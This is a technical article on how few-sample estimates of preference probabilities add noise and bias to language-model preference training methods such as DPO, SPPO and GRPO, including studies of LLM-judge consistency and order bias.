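# Noise from Estimating Preference Probabilities with Very Few Samples

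## What probability do these methods estimate, and from how many comparisons?

Preference optimisation methods train language models on comparisons between responses. A model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best one, and training raises the probability of responses like it. The judge can be a person, a small model that predicts people's choices (a preference model), or a general-purpose language model prompted to choose between the responses. Developers use these methods late in training, mostly for qualities that no automatic test can check, such as helpfulness, tone or good writing.

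The theory uses probabilities because judges are inconsistent. Two people often disagree about the same pair of responses, and a language model that reasons before it answers can reach different verdicts on different runs. The basic one is the *preference probability*, written $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$: the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for the prompt $x$. Many methods also need the probability that a response beats a typical response from the model. Training has only estimates of these probabilities, often from between one and five comparisons. How much the small number of comparisons matters depends on which probability a method uses and how the estimate enters its training formula.

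### From a verdict to a loss

In this literature, a *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier model used during training to measure how far the policy has moved.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as an oracle that returns 1 with probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities for the two sides of a pair sum to 1, and a response compared with itself has probability 1/2. A recorded 1 or 0 is a *hard label*. Some judges report a probability instead, which training can use directly as a *soft label*. If the preference probability is 0.6, the soft label is 0.6, while a hard label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Hard labels therefore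 average 0.6, but each one is off by either 0.4 or 0.6.

*Sampling noise* is the error that comes from using few comparisons, and it shrinks as more are made. *Judge error* is the difference between the judge's own preference probability and the one it stands in for, such as that of human readers. Asking the same judge more times doesn't reduce judge error.

The standard model of preference probabilities dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the preference probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

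$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 1/2, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its original form, fits such a reward to a set of comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

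The second term is the KL penalty. The *log-ratio* of a response, $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the new policy's own responses. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by $\beta$, so it grows as the policy drifts away from the reference. Its main purpose is to limit *over-optimisation*, in which further training raises the judge's score while true quality falls.

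Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this makes a response's reward equal to $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one subtracts one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$:

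$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The data usually contain one hard label per pair. If the judge had labelled the same pair many times, the average loss would be lowest where $\beta$ times the difference of log-ratios equals the log-odds of the preference, which is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ for the pair above. Dividing these log-odds by $\beta$ gives the *training target*, the value towards which a loss pushes a log-ratio or a difference of log-ratios. With a single label, the loss on that pair has no finite target because it keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. Only the rest of the data and the limited number of training steps keep the gap from growing further.

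### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a judge who mostly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no three numbers fit that pattern. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, drop the scores and work with preference probabilities directly. Their method, SPPO, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For this it needs a response's *win rate against the policy*, the preference probability averaged over opponents drawn from the policy:

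$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

An exact value would require a comparison with every response the model could write, but SPPO uses five responses. In round $t$, with current policy $\pi_t$, it processes each prompt as follows.

1. Sample $K = 5$ responses from $\pi_t$. ($K$ is the number of responses sampled per prompt and compared with one another.)
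2. Score the pairs with PairRM, a preference model of 0.4 billion parameters. For each pair PairRM outputs a relative score $s$, and $\sigma(s)$ serves as the preference probability.
3. Average each response's five probabilities, counting its tie with itself as 1/2. This average is the estimated win rate, $\widehat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$.
4. Keep the response with the highest mean PairRM score and the one with the lowest, and discard the other three.
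5. Train the next policy to minimise, for both of the remaining responses, the squared error

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\widehat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2, \qquad \eta = 1000$$

SPPO's log-ratio has the previous round's policy in the denominator, while DPO's has a fixed reference policy. SPPO also has no separate KL penalty. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps SPPO's loss and adds a KL penalty, along with other penalties for moving away from the reference policy.

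Saying that each SPPO win rate comes from five comparisons slightly overstates the evidence, because each response is compared with only four others. The five responses make ten distinct pairs. The fifth term in each average is the response's tie with itself, which causes mild *shrinkage* by multiplying the estimate's distance from 1/2 by 4/5. PairRM outputs soft labels (probabilities rather than wins or losses) and always gives the same pair the same score, so repeating a comparison would add no information. All the sampling noise in SPPO's win rates therefore comes from which five responses the policy generated.

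The algorithm allows training on all five responses, but Wu and colleagues kept only two for a fair comparison with earlier work that ran DPO in rounds on one pair per prompt. They split about 60,000 prompts into three portions and used one portion per round. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 17.1% to 28.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where GPT-4-Turbo is both judge and opponent. The best model in their comparison from DPO in rounds, which the company Snorkel trained with the same PairRM judge, reached 26.4%. So estimates from four opponents are good enough to train on, at least with this judge and at this scale, though we can't determine from the final score how much better an exact win rate would have done.

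The squared error comes from the multiplicative-weights update, an algorithm from the 1990s for learning to play games. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives an equation for the log-ratio,

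$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

and SPPO trains a network to satisfy it approximately. Two substitutions turn the equation into the loss in step 5. The estimated win rate replaces the true one, and the constant $\eta/2$ replaces $\log Z(x)$, which would otherwise need an average over everything the policy could write.

The training target depends on the constant used for $\log Z$, which Wu and colleagues work out for two extreme judges. If every preference is the result of a fair coin flip, $\log Z$ approaches $\eta/2$ as $K$ grows. If the judge ranks all responses in a strict order, it approaches $\log\frac{e^\eta - 1}{\eta}$, which is about $0.54\,\eta$ for $\eta = 1$ but nearly $\eta$ for $\eta = 1000$. They chose the lower value, $\eta/2$, reasoning that human preferences are often inconsistent, and they add that the constant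 acts as a baseline for reducing variance and need not be exact. Tang and colleagues keep 1/2 because estimating the average win rate from a small batch would introduce its own error. Another argument for 1/2 is that a policy playing against itself wins half the time, so the true average win rate of its own responses is exactly 1/2 in every round, and estimating it would only add noise.

The average of SPPO's policies over $T$ rounds provably approaches the Nash equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ if $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The theorem assumes exact win rates and a network that can represent each update. The experiments ran three rounds at $\eta = 1000$, where the bound is too loose to be informative. SPPO is therefore better regarded as a practical method with a game-theoretic derivation than as an implementation of the theorem.

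### One prompt, worked through

The table below gives invented preference probabilities for five responses, A to E, to a single prompt. Each entry is the probability that the row's response is preferred to the column's.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Estimated win rate | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.65 | +150 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 | +90 |
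| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 | +20 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −30 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −230 |

No Bradley-Terry scores could produce this table. A beats C with probability 0.70 and C beats D with probability 0.70, which under Bradley-Terry would force A to beat D with probability 0.84. The table has 0.55. SPPO needs no such consistency and simply averages each row. A has the highest mean score and E the lowest, so these two go into the training set. (The selection uses mean PairRM scores, which are log-odds, so a lopsided win counts for more there than in the win rate. Here both orderings agree, but they need not.)

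A's target is $1000 \times (0.65 - 0.5) = 150$. Taken literally, this target means the next policy should make A about $10^{65}$ times as likely as before. Such an increase can be possible because a response of several hundred words starts with a minute probability, but many responses could not reach the target because no probability can exceed 1. The exact update would not require such an increase. If these five responses were everything the policy could write, each with probability 1/5, then $\log Z$ would be about 648 instead of 500, and A's log-ratio would be $\log 5 \approx 1.6$, which would raise its probability from 1/5 to almost 1.

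In practice the targets probably act more as weights on the updates than as values the log-ratios reach, because each round makes only one pass over its prompts at a very low learning rate. At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so the gradient of the squared error for a response is proportional to its estimated win rate minus 1/2. The update pushes A's log-ratio up with weight 150 and E's down with weight 230. An error of 0.01 in an estimated win rate changes the target, and therefore the weight, by 10.

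Changing one opponent can easily cause such errors. Suppose the policy had generated a near-copy of A instead of E, and the judge preferred A to it with probability 0.50. A's estimated win rate would fall from 0.65 to 0.57, and its target from 150 to 70, even though neither A nor the judge had changed.

The difference between the targets of A and E is 380 whatever constant replaces $\log Z$, because the constant cancels. Several methods therefore train on differences of log-ratios. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that plays against several opponents at once, such as its own earlier versions. Like the earlier methods IPO and INPO, it also replaces the estimated win rates with a fixed number, so one hard label per pair is enough.

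### Rewards from a few comparisons

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses pairwise judgments in reinforcement learning instead, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses above the mean and lowers the probability of those below it. A pairwise judge does not give a reward for a single response, so developers have to build one from comparisons during training. The number of possible pairs grows from 28 in a group of 8 to 120 in a group of 16.

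Some methods compare every pair of responses in a group. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets a response's reward to its average win rate against the rest of the group, which is SPPO's estimate without the response's tie with itself. This made training take roughly six times as long as with a judge that scores one response at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), about an NVIDIA model, also compares all pairs to get a high-quality signal, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes the all-pairs win rate as a baseline. *MatrixReward* (2026) computes a separate all-pairs win rate for each criterion in a rubric and counts a tie as half a win.

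A ring needs far fewer comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, samples 16 responses per prompt and compares each with the next, and the last with the first. Each response therefore appears in two of the 16 comparisons, once in each position, which offsets a judge's tendency to favour whichever text comes first or second. The judge gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and also ranks the pair on a six-point scale, which breaks the tie if the scores are equal. The reward is the average of a response's two scores, before adjustments for length. Each score is a grade given in view of one rival, rather than a hard or soft label. It keeps much of the information that a hard label would lose, since two hard labels allow only the win rates 0, 1/2 and 1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses the same ring of 16 and forces the judge to rank each pair,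 so that a group never ends up with identical rewards.

Tournaments fall between a ring and all pairs in the number of comparisons they need. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software agents using the model itself as judge. It compares successful attempts only with each other, and likewise failed ones. For five or more attempts, it schedules rounds much like a Swiss chess tournament, pairing attempts with similar numbers of wins. Eight attempts require five rounds, which cover 20 of the 28 possible pairs. *ArenaRL* (2026) favors a seeded knockout tournament, in which the number of comparisons grows only linearly with group size.

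The designs with the fewest comparisons give each response a single opponent, so what they estimate depends on how that opponent is chosen. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one response at random from the group and compares all the others with it, giving a reward of +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Because the opponent is a random draw from the policy, each verdict is an unbiased but very noisy sample of the response's win rate against the policy. However, the whole group shares that opponent, so an unusually weak one makes nearly every response look good. Jia and colleagues discard prompts on which the rewards are too one-sided. They also tried using two votes and giving +1 only to responses that win both. If the votes are independent, the chance of earning +1 is the square of the preference probability, so a response with a preference probability of 0.6 earns +1 only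 36% of the time.

*RRC* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which the opponent is the policy's greedy response, produced by choosing the most likely next word at every step. The reward is a soft label, the judge's probability that the sampled response is better. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) drops NVIDIA's earlier ring and compares every response with one fixed response from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B-it, averaging the judge's scores over the items of a rubric. Both designs remove the randomness of choosing an opponent, but they estimate how well a response does against one particular opponent rather than against the policy's responses in general. A response can do well against that opponent and still lose to most of what the policy writes, and repeating the comparison would not reveal this.

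| Method | What it estimates | Comparisons | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference probability of one pair, through a difference of rewards | Usually 1 per pair | Hard |
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | Win rate against the policy | 4 per response, plus a self-tie | Soft |
| MNPO, Wu and colleagues | Difference of two win rates, without computing either | 1 per pair | Hard |
| Jia and colleagues | Win against one random member of the group | 1 per response (2 in a variant) | Hard |
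| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Average score beside two neighbours in a ring | 2 per response | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | Win rate against the rest of the group | All other members of the group | Hard, then averaged |
| Greedy opponent, as in *RRC* | Preference probability over the policy's greedy response | 1 per response | Soft |
| *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* | Standing among attempts with the same outcome | 5 per attempt in a group of 8 | Winner of each pair |
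| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Quality beside one fixed outside response | 1 opponent per response | Rubric scores, averaged |

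## How large is the random error?

An estimated win rate can be off for three reasons. The judge may give a different verdict if it is run again on the same pair. The few sampled opponents may be stronger or weaker than the policy's usual responses. The judge may also be wrong (judge error). The first two make up the sampling noise, and the formulas below cover only that.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and the judge prefers A 80% of the time. If three of the judge's first five verdicts favor A, the estimate is 0.6. Sampling noise accounts for the gap between 0.6 and 0.8, and judge error accounts for the gap between 0.8 and 0.7. Ten thousand more verdicts would move the estimate to about 0.8, which is 0.1 higher than the rate at which people prefer A.

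### Five verdicts on one pair

If a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$ and gives $n$ independent verdicts, the share of wins for $y$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. At $p = 0.8$ and $n = 5$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 5} \approx 0.18$, about as much as one verdict changes the estimate (0.2). The estimate equals 0.8 only 41% of the time. In another 33% of cases all five verdicts agree, and the data look the same as those from a judge who always gives the same verdict.

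Some methods keep only the majority verdict. The table gives the chance that the majority picks the response that the judge prefers less often.

| Preference probability | Standard error, 5 verdicts | All 5 agree | Majority wrong, 1 verdict | 3 verdicts | 5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 9% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 33% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 59% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
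| 0.95 | 0.10 | 77% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Voting works well on pairs that were already fairly clear and does little for close ones. Estimating a probability precisely takes many verdicts for both kinds of pair, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of verdicts. At $p = 0.8$, a standard error of 0.09 requires 20 verdicts and one of 0.02 requires 400.

### From one pair to a win rate

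Estimating a win rate against the policy adds a second source of random error, because the opponents are random too. Suppose the policy independently generates $K$ opponents for a response $y$, and the judge gives $m$ verdicts on each pairing. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to opponent $k$, and let $q$ be the true win rate. The estimate $\hat q$ is the fraction of the $Km$ verdicts that favor $y$.

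Hold the opponents fixed first. The share of wins against opponent $k$ then has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/m$. Averaging over $K$ opponents divides the typical value of this by $K$, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/(Km)$. Now let the opponents vary. The average of $K$ independent draws of $p_k$ has variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)/K$. By the law of total variance the two parts add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{K} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{Km}$$

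More opponents reduce both terms, while repeated verdicts on the same opponents reduce only the second. (For SPPO, $K-1$ belongs in the formula, before the self-tie shrinks the result.)

The two numerators sum to $q(1-q)$, so with one verdict per opponent the variance is $q(1-q)/K$, regardless of how much of the noise comes from verdicts and how much from opponents. A response with a true win rate of 0.8 that meets five opponents once each has the same standard error as before, 0.18. Five verdicts against a single opponent would give a worse estimate of the win rate, because repeating the comparison does not reduce the $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ term.

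If the judge outputs its preference probability $p_k$ instead of a win or loss sampled with that probability, the second term disappears. The first term remains, as in SPPO.

How much a soft label helps depends on the judge. In the invented five-response example, suppose the policy writes each response with probability 1/5. Response A's preference probabilities are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.90, with mean 0.65 and variance 0.02. A hard label adds the mean of $p(1-p)$, about 0.21, to that variance. With four random opponents, the standard error is 0.07 from soft labels and 0.24 from one hard label each. On SPPO's scale of $\eta = 1000$, with A's tie against itself included, A's target would average 120, with a standard deviation of 57 from soft labels and 191 from hard ones. Hard labels would make the target zero or negative 44% of the time, while soft labels could never make it negative,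 because no response in the example beats A more than half the time.

The example favors soft labels because its probabilities are moderate. If a judge is almost certain about every pair, each $p_k$ is close to 0 or 1, so the mean of $p(1-p)$ is tiny and the variance between opponents makes up nearly all of $q(1-q)$. Soft labels from such a judge would be only slightly less noisy than hard labels.

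### The errors within a prompt are linked

The variance formula applies to one response at a time. When $K$ responses to a prompt serve as one another's opponents, their errors depend on each other for two reasons.

Every comparison affects two estimates, because a win for one response is a loss for the other. With $K = 5$ and one hard label per pair, reversing the verdict between A and E would lower A's estimated win rate by 0.2 and raise E's by 0.2. The gap between their SPPO targets would change by 400, which is more than the 380 that separates them in the example.

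The other is that responses share opponents. For two given responses $i$ and $j$, with self-ties counted as in SPPO, the covariance of the estimates is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat q_i, \hat q_j) = \frac{K-2}{K^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi}\big(p_i(y'),\, p_j(y')\big) - \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{K^2 m}$$

Here $p_i(y')$ is the probability that the judge prefers response $i$ to opponent $y'$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that it prefers $i$ to $j$. The first term comes from the shared opponents and is usually positive, because an opponent that is weak against one response tends to be weak against the others. This part of the error partly cancels when a method subtracts one win rate from another. The second term comes from the direct comparison between $i$ and $j$ and is negative, and the error from that comparison doubles in the subtraction. With a soft-label judge, the second term disappears.

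The estimated win rates also always sum to $K/2$. The two preference probabilities for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs sum to 1, and the $K$ self-ties add another $K/2$, for a total of $K^2/2$. Dividing this by $K$ gives $K/2$. In the example, 0.65, 0.59, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.27 sum to 2.5.

The estimated win rates of five sampled responses always average 1/2, but their true win rates need not. Suppose the policy happens to write five good responses, each of which would beat 70% of its usual output. Their estimated win rates still average 1/2, so unless all five tie, at least one falls below 1/2 and training lowers its probability. A better judge or repeated verdicts would not prevent this. A larger group would make it rarer, and over many prompts lucky and unlucky groups tend to offset each other.

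The link is strongest at $K = 2$, which Wu and colleagues also tried. The winner's estimate is then $(1/2 + p)/2$ and the loser's is 1 minus that. Both training targets come from one comparison, so any error in it moves them by the same amount in opposite directions.

### How often do judges contradict themselves?

Repeated trials measure the verdict noise directly. Two independent verdicts on the same pair disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the disagreement rate between runs estimates the $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ in the formula.

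Current language-model judges change only a small share of their verdicts when given the same prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent identical comparison prompts twice to five models. On pairs of responses to varied user questions, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8% of its verdicts, Gemini 3.8 Flash 3.0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 3.6%, Qwen3.8-27B 8.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 9.3%. On mathematics and science questions, where one response was clearer by design, the models changed between 0.4% and 2.6% of their verdicts. Judges that apply yes-or-no criteria to single responses, which some developers use as training rewards, are about as consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), two verdicts on the same criterion agreed about 95% of the time.

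But a steady judge does not make the estimated win rate much more accurate. If two runs disagree on 5% of pairs, the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 0.025. For a response with a true win rate of 0.65, $q(1-q)$ is about 0.23, so differences between opponents account for almost 90% of the variance. With four opponents, judging every pair five times instead of once would lower the standard error only from 0.24 to 0.23.

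These averages also combine pairs on which a judge is consistent with pairs on which it is not. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same inputs at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Between two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark. It was unanimous on most items, but on those where its verdicts varied at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, as would be expected from a preference probability of about 0.72. For the other judges, the share of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud servers batch and route requests but did not isolate the cause, and stored answers may have hidden some of the variation.

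Most of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same model ranked first in all ten runs, and the same models made up the top three and the top five. This averaging doesn't help a training target, because each target is estimated from a few verdicts about a single prompt.

The random error looks larger for closely matched pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of good responses and had two small OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. (This counts the minority's share, so a preference probability of 0.8 scores 20% here and 32% by Ayyagari's measure.) The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. On average, it took 11 verdicts for a majority to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the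 time. Three would have been enough if every pair had the average rate of 13.6%, so the close calls are what raise the number needed. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so some of the instability may come from order.

One policy's responses to the same prompt are probably closer in quality than most benchmark pairs, so these close calls are likely to be more common in training. Verdicts also vary more at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

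### Swapping the order

Judges are often far less consistent when the two responses trade places than when the same prompt is repeated. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 news articles at nearly equal length, then had four judges pick the better summary in each pair. They repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles. The table shows the results when the summaries came before the article in the prompt.

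| Judge | Verdicts that changed on an identical repeat | Pairs whose winner changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o-mini almost never contradicted itself when a comparison was repeated, but the order of the summaries decided the winner in nearly half of its pairs. Most judges favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 1%. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can barely tell two summaries apart. Allowing ties made the two orders disagree more often in six of eight settings. But when judges rated each criterion separately, allowing ties and also having them write an analysis of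 each summary first reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%.

Other studies also find that swapping the order of the two responses changes more verdicts than repeating the comparison. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open models with all randomness turned off. Repeating 100 comparisons changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, 16 of them for consistency. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts, but the response in one position won about 69% of its comparisons. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench and 17% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench.

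The newest judges seem much better. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than a plain repeat did for the 2026 models, compared with 21 more for GPT-4o and 37 more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, their pairs had a known better response, while the summaries in the study by Zarei and colleagues were close to paraphrases, so the material probably explains part of the difference. Closeness clearly mattered in *FrontierFinance* (2026), where three judges compared finance queries and swapping the order changed the consensus on 28% of close calls, 11% of clear ones and 2% of very clear ones.

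If the developer always presents the two options in the same order, an order effect is judge error, and repeating the question reproduces it. Randomizing the order turns the effect into sampling noise. A judge that always follows position then picks each option half the time, so the estimate is right on average, but $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 for that pair, its largest possible value. At the reversal rates of 24% to 53% that Zarei and colleagues found under forced choice, randomizing would add roughly 0.06 to 0.13 to the mean of $p(1-p)$, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 from the same judges' repeat noise.

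Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option (a soft label) instead of text. When a call was repeated, the typical model's probability moved by only 0.003, so one call provides nearly as much information as many calls would. All eight models still showed order bias. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes this bias by construction but requires twice as many calls. It changed the models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

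## When does random error become systematic error?

Sampling noise averages out over many prompts if the training target increases linearly with the estimate. This is true of SPPO, where an estimated win rate that is 0.1 too high adds 100 to the target and one that is 0.1 too low subtracts 100, so the two errors cancel. Errors don't cancel this way if a method takes the log-odds of the estimate or selects responses because their estimates are high or low. SPPO's formula also adds two fixed errors, and GRPO adds another when it divides by a standard deviation computed from a small group.

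### The log-odds of a few verdicts

DPO's training target is the log-odds of the preference divided by $\beta$. Log-odds change quickly when the probability is near 0 or 1. Going from a preference probability of 0.99 to 0.993 raises them about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6. An estimate from a few verdicts is often exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a response that the judge prefers with probability 0.8. If the few recorded verdicts all favour it, the estimate is 1, and the best-fitting DPO policy gives the losing response zero probability. A stronger KL penalty doesn't change this, because an estimate of 1 implies an infinite reward gap, which stays infinite when divided by any $\beta$. With the true value of 0.8, the penalty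 works as intended. If there were only these two responses and they started out equally likely, the fitted policy would split 80/20 at $\beta = 1$ and about 53/47 at $\beta = 10$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reproduced the problem with three possible responses and one verdict on each of the three pairs. The verdicts formed a strict order, and DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried. DPO also drives the probability of a response with no recorded wins to zero. They expect this second case to be much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

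A strict order among three responses is weak evidence of a real preference. If a coin flip decides each of the three pairwise comparisons, the result is a strict order 75% of the time and a cycle otherwise. Which response comes out on top is random, but whenever there is a strict order, the fitted policy puts all its probability on the top response.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model trains on the same wins and losses but seems less affected. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. A perfect fit to unanimous verdicts would need infinite reward differences here too, but developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection, which reward-model distillation (training the policy to match a fitted reward model) can restore. Gheshlaghi Azar and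 colleagues propose the IPO loss, which replaces the log-odds with a bounded function.

The argument describes the minimum of the loss, which DPO runs on language models don't reach because training stops early and one network has to fit all the prompts at once. The zero probability is therefore best understood as the value the loss pushes toward, and early stopping as a rough substitute for the missing penalty.

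More verdicts on the same pair reduce the error, but slowly if the preference is strong. At a preference probability of 0.8, five verdicts all favour the better response 33% of the time, ten verdicts 11% of the time and twenty verdicts 1% of the time. At 0.95, twenty verdicts are still unanimous 36% of the time. New prompts help only to the extent that the network treats them as similar to the old ones.

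A standard correction in statistics adds half a win and half a loss before taking the log-odds. Five wins out of five then count as 5.5 to 0.5, which gives $\log 11 \approx 2.40$ instead of infinity. For a preference probability of 0.8, weighting each possible result of five verdicts by its probability gives an average of

$$0.328(2.40) + 0.410(1.10) + 0.205(0.34) - 0.051(0.34) - 0.006(1.10) \approx 1.28$$

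The true value is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the corrected estimate is about 8% too low on average. For any single pair, this bias is small compared with the estimate's standard deviation of 0.88. But the bias has the same sign for every pair with a clear favourite, so a larger dataset does not cancel it.

| Preference probability | True log-odds | Average corrected estimate, 1 verdict | 5 verdicts | 10 verdicts |
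|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 2.09 | 2.50 |

With five verdicts, the corrected log-odds can never exceed 2.40, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.917, so estimates of stronger preferences are always too weak. This is probably the safer error because it keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, whereas the uncorrected log-odds can move it arbitrarily far away.

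### Choosing the best and the worst

Many methods sample several responses and train only on those with the highest and lowest scores. If the scores are noisy, the highest score partly reflects luck and overstates the response's quality.

Suppose a policy writes five equally good responses and the judge flips a coin for each of the ten pairs. Some response wins all four of its comparisons in 31% of groups. The best record is three wins in another 66%, and all five responses win twice in the remaining 2%. On average, the response that looks best wins 82% of its four comparisons and the one that looks worst wins 18%, although both have a true win rate of 50%.

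On SPPO's scale, with the self-tie included, these results give average targets of about +258 and −258. This gap of 516 is larger than the gap of 380 between A and E in the worked example, where the responses differed in quality. Which response scores highest is random, so over many prompts the policy does not learn to prefer any particular kind of response. But the updates are still too large, because prompts with equally good responses produce updates as large as informative prompts do. A soft-label judge would avoid this by reporting 0.5 for every pair.

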